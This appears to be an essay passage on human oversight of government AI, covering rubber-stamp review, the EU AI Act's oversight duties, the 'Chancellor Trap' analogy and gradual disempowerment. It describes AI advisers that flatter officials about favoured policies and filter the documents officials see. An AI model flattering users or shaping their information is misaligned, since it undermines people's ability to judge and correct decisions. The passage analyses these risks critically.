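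Perfect monitoring would raise this only to 36%, while training enough people to increase the chance of a replacement from 50% to 80% would raise it to 52%. A town that spends its whole safety budget on screens and alarms may therefore gain less than one that pays two people to stay familiar with the pumps.

A system is easiest to withdraw before anyone depends on it. If the software fails its tests before the flood town has installed it, the council can keep its pump operators. Withdrawing the software ten years after installation might leave the town without working floodgates.

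### The person who signs

Many governments try to keep control by having a person review the software's output. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The policies can then make things worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it. Danaher's doubts about human review concern processes that no reviewer can understand, but Green's criticism also covers simpler ones. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit both to democratic review.

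Newer experiments on reviewers have had more mixed results. In a 2023 study, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave Dutch participants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found no sign that people followed the algorithm more readily. In an experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whichever source it came from. This pattern did not appear in a further experiment with 1,345 civil servants, run soon after a scandal over the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm. The scandal may have made officials more careful, which would mean that oversight can improve when people know how it has failed. But the experiments tested single decisions, and an official who sees the same software give sensible advice every day for two years may behave differently.

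Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes some of these problems into account. It covers "high-risk" systems, including software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much;
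- disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as machinery.

Article 14 helps officials notice and judge problems, and the stop button gives them some power over a particular system, but the article does little to provide a replacement. An official who stops the benefits software still has to pay several thousand families by Friday, and if nobody else can work out what they are owed, she will probably start it again. Warning her about the dangers of relying on the software does not give her more time.

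Suppose an official receives 60 drafted decisions a day. Reading and signing each one takes two minutes, which leaves six hours of an eight-hour day for checking drafts against the original records. Each check takes another 40 minutes, so she can check nine drafts. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, she signs about one bad decision a day and catches one roughly every five or six days. Because her checks find nothing on most days, a manager who looked at these figures might well ask her to stop checking and sign more.

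### The Chancellor Trap

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compares officials in this position with Chinese emperors. Under the Ming dynasty, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document that reached the court. Only the emperor could approve it in red ink or write a different answer, but there were so many documents that the secretaries' draft usually became the decision. In Niu's terms, the emperor kept *auctoritas*, the right to decide, while *potestas*, the working capacity to govern, passed to his secretaries.

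Two older episodes show other ways to lose control. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs began as messengers and came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. If he learned of a famine only after approving a military campaign, he could not consider it in his decision. In the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer, called it a horse and later punished the officials who had said it was a deer. This worked even if nobody believed him, because officials learned that it was dangerous to contradict him.

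Niu sees a counterpart to each in AI systems that advise governments. A language model writes the draft, and search software selects the documents that the model and the official see. Because developers train models partly on what human raters like, a model may tell a minister that her favourite policy is sound, whether or not it is. The comparison with Zhao Gao is the loosest, since officials don't go to prison for disagreeing with a language model. The comparison with the Ming secretaries is much closer, because in both cases approving a competent draft takes far less work than reconstructing what it is based on.

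Better software could make this worse. Niu cites tests from 2024 in which specialised legal research tools gave false information in roughly 17% to 33% of cases. A lawyer who found errors that often would keep checking the answers. If only one answer in a thousand were wrong, she would probably stop, even if the remaining errors were serious.

Niu also suspects that skilled administrations hide their failures, sometimes without meaning to. Digital systems can absorb complaints before they become public, so citizens see few complaints whether officials are solving problems or hiding them. Australia and the Netherlands both had highly digitised governments when Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal harmed people. In the Dutch case, a risk score that counted dual nationality as a sign of fraud sent families into rigid debt collection. Case officers could in theory review individual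 files, but in practice hardly anything could clear a family of suspicion.

To test the idea, Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a United Nations index of online public services and a public database of AI incidents. When a country's index rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, its chance of having any incident in the database the following year fell by about ten percentage points. The evidence is thin because it rests on 80 observations, the main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and many incidents in the database involve companies rather than governments. Niu acknowledges that countries with fewer recorded incidents may simply be safer.

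Niu's remedies do not depend on that result. Niu proposes that software should record which documents it found and which it left out, with a reason for each, and that officials should have to examine evidence or write down their own reasons before signing an important decision. People who are not responsible for the system's speed or sales should be able to block its release, and every important draft should come with a case against it. In the flood town, a list of excluded documents might show that the software had left out a report on the broken gauge because the report was more than five years old.

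A written counter-argument helps less if it comes from the same model as the draft, since the model may miss the same things both times. These measures also slow decisions. A compulsory two-week pause would leave a family with a ruined kitchen waiting longer for money, so the town might reserve the delays for decisions to refuse money.

### Why a state needs its citizens

A council can ignore residents who notice a failure, understand it and have a better plan, unless they can impose consequences for being ignored. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could slowly remove this ability. People influence their governments through votes and also, less visibly, because states cannot function without them. Citizens do the work, pay the taxes, staff the offices and serve as soldiers and police officers. A government that treats them badly risks strikes, unpaid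 taxes and orders that nobody carries out.

As AI takes over this work, governments have less reason to care whether people cooperate. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. A ministry replaces clerks because software is cheaper, and an army buys drones because they do not get tired. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and government to reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence and popular ideas affect which laws people accept.

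Suppose the flood town collects 20 million euros a year in tax, 16 million of it from residents' wages. If a fifth of the residents refuse to pay, the town loses 3.2 million, or 16% of its income. Twenty years later, it collects 40 million, nearly all from a data centre and only 2 million from residents. The same protest now costs the town 400,000 euros, or 1%. The owner of the data centre could do far more damage by threatening to leave, so the mayor will probably give his concerns priority over the residents'.

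The main historical evidence comes from states that depend on income from oil or minerals. Their rulers rely less on an educated, productive population, so they have less reason to provide schools or freedom. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's argument that AI could have a similar effect, which they call the "intelligence curse". *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say. The Gulf states are therefore better evidence that people can lose power, or never gain it, while living fairly well. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained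 one.

*Position* concludes that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after people. Acting early makes sense, but the tax could also deepen the problem, because a state that depends on the revenue needs its AI companies more than its workers. Much would depend on whether citizens had a firm right to the money. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, but since 2016 its politicians have repeatedly paid less than the traditional formula would have provided.

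### Votes, owners and time to respond

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the worry that AI will disempower people by saying they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Votes matter, and most of Norway's institutions work because politicians accept election results. But elections also rely on people to enforce the results. If a defeated president refuses to leave, police officers and soldiers can decline to protect him. Automated guards might do whatever their operator told them, so an election would be safest where nobody could command all of them.

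*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and machines and receive the income from them, and governments could tax what AI systems earned. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have good reason to listen. The essay guesses that a world in which AI reliably does what people want but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not reliably do what people want.

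This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. It is little comfort to the residents of the flood town, who would be about as powerless under 30 owners as under a machine. It is also unclear how much power the people at the top would keep. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, and he has no say in the rates. But kings had plenty of warning that they were losing that power, and it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution to establish that Parliament would decide.

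*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are selfish and make mistakes, so refusing help from a competent AI system that truly serves them could be a serious mistake. The essay compares keeping people in charge with letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. But parents expect a child to take over eventually, and it also matters a great deal whom the system serves. If the town's software serves "the town", somebody has to decide whose wishes count when the mayor and the residents disagree.

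Competition makes restraint harder. Imagine two regions that both want to keep people in charge of their economies. Each gets a benefit of 3 a year if both do so and 1 if both hand over to AI. If only one hands over, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, each does better by handing over, whatever the other does. If they expect to face each other again, and each would answer a betrayal by handing over for good, restraint pays as long as the chance of another year is at least one half:

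(5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies on a repeated game of this kind when it says that a small number of leaders could cooperate. The argument works if a region that falls behind can still respond the next year. But if the first region to hand over power gains a permanent lead, the others cannot punish it later.

The essay also suggests that because the change would be gradual, people could deal with problems as they appeared, with help from AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and doubts that societies would become powerless without resisting. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback in which each loss of influence leads to the next, but leave out feedback that works the other way, such as protest, political conflict and refusal to use the technology. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex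 Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it.

People may also react before AI has changed very much. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause a sudden break in society, a "social singularity", even if the AI never arrived. Jedlička offers historical comparisons as illustrations, not predictions, so they cannot show that resistance would succeed. Its timing would matter a great deal. Pump operators can stop a town by striking while it still needs them, but ten years later they might only be able to protest.

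Kulveit and colleagues regard rules that require human oversight as a stopgap, because the pressure to remove people would continue. In the flood town, a stopgap might be a drill in which the council switches off the software for one week each autumn and a crew of residents runs the gates and pumps. In the first year, the crew finds that the hand wheel on the eastern gate has rusted solid and that only one retired operator remembers the order for starting the pumps. The drill costs 40,000 euros a year. Councillors are most likely to cut it after the software has worked well for a long time, when few people outside the crew would know how to start the pumps.
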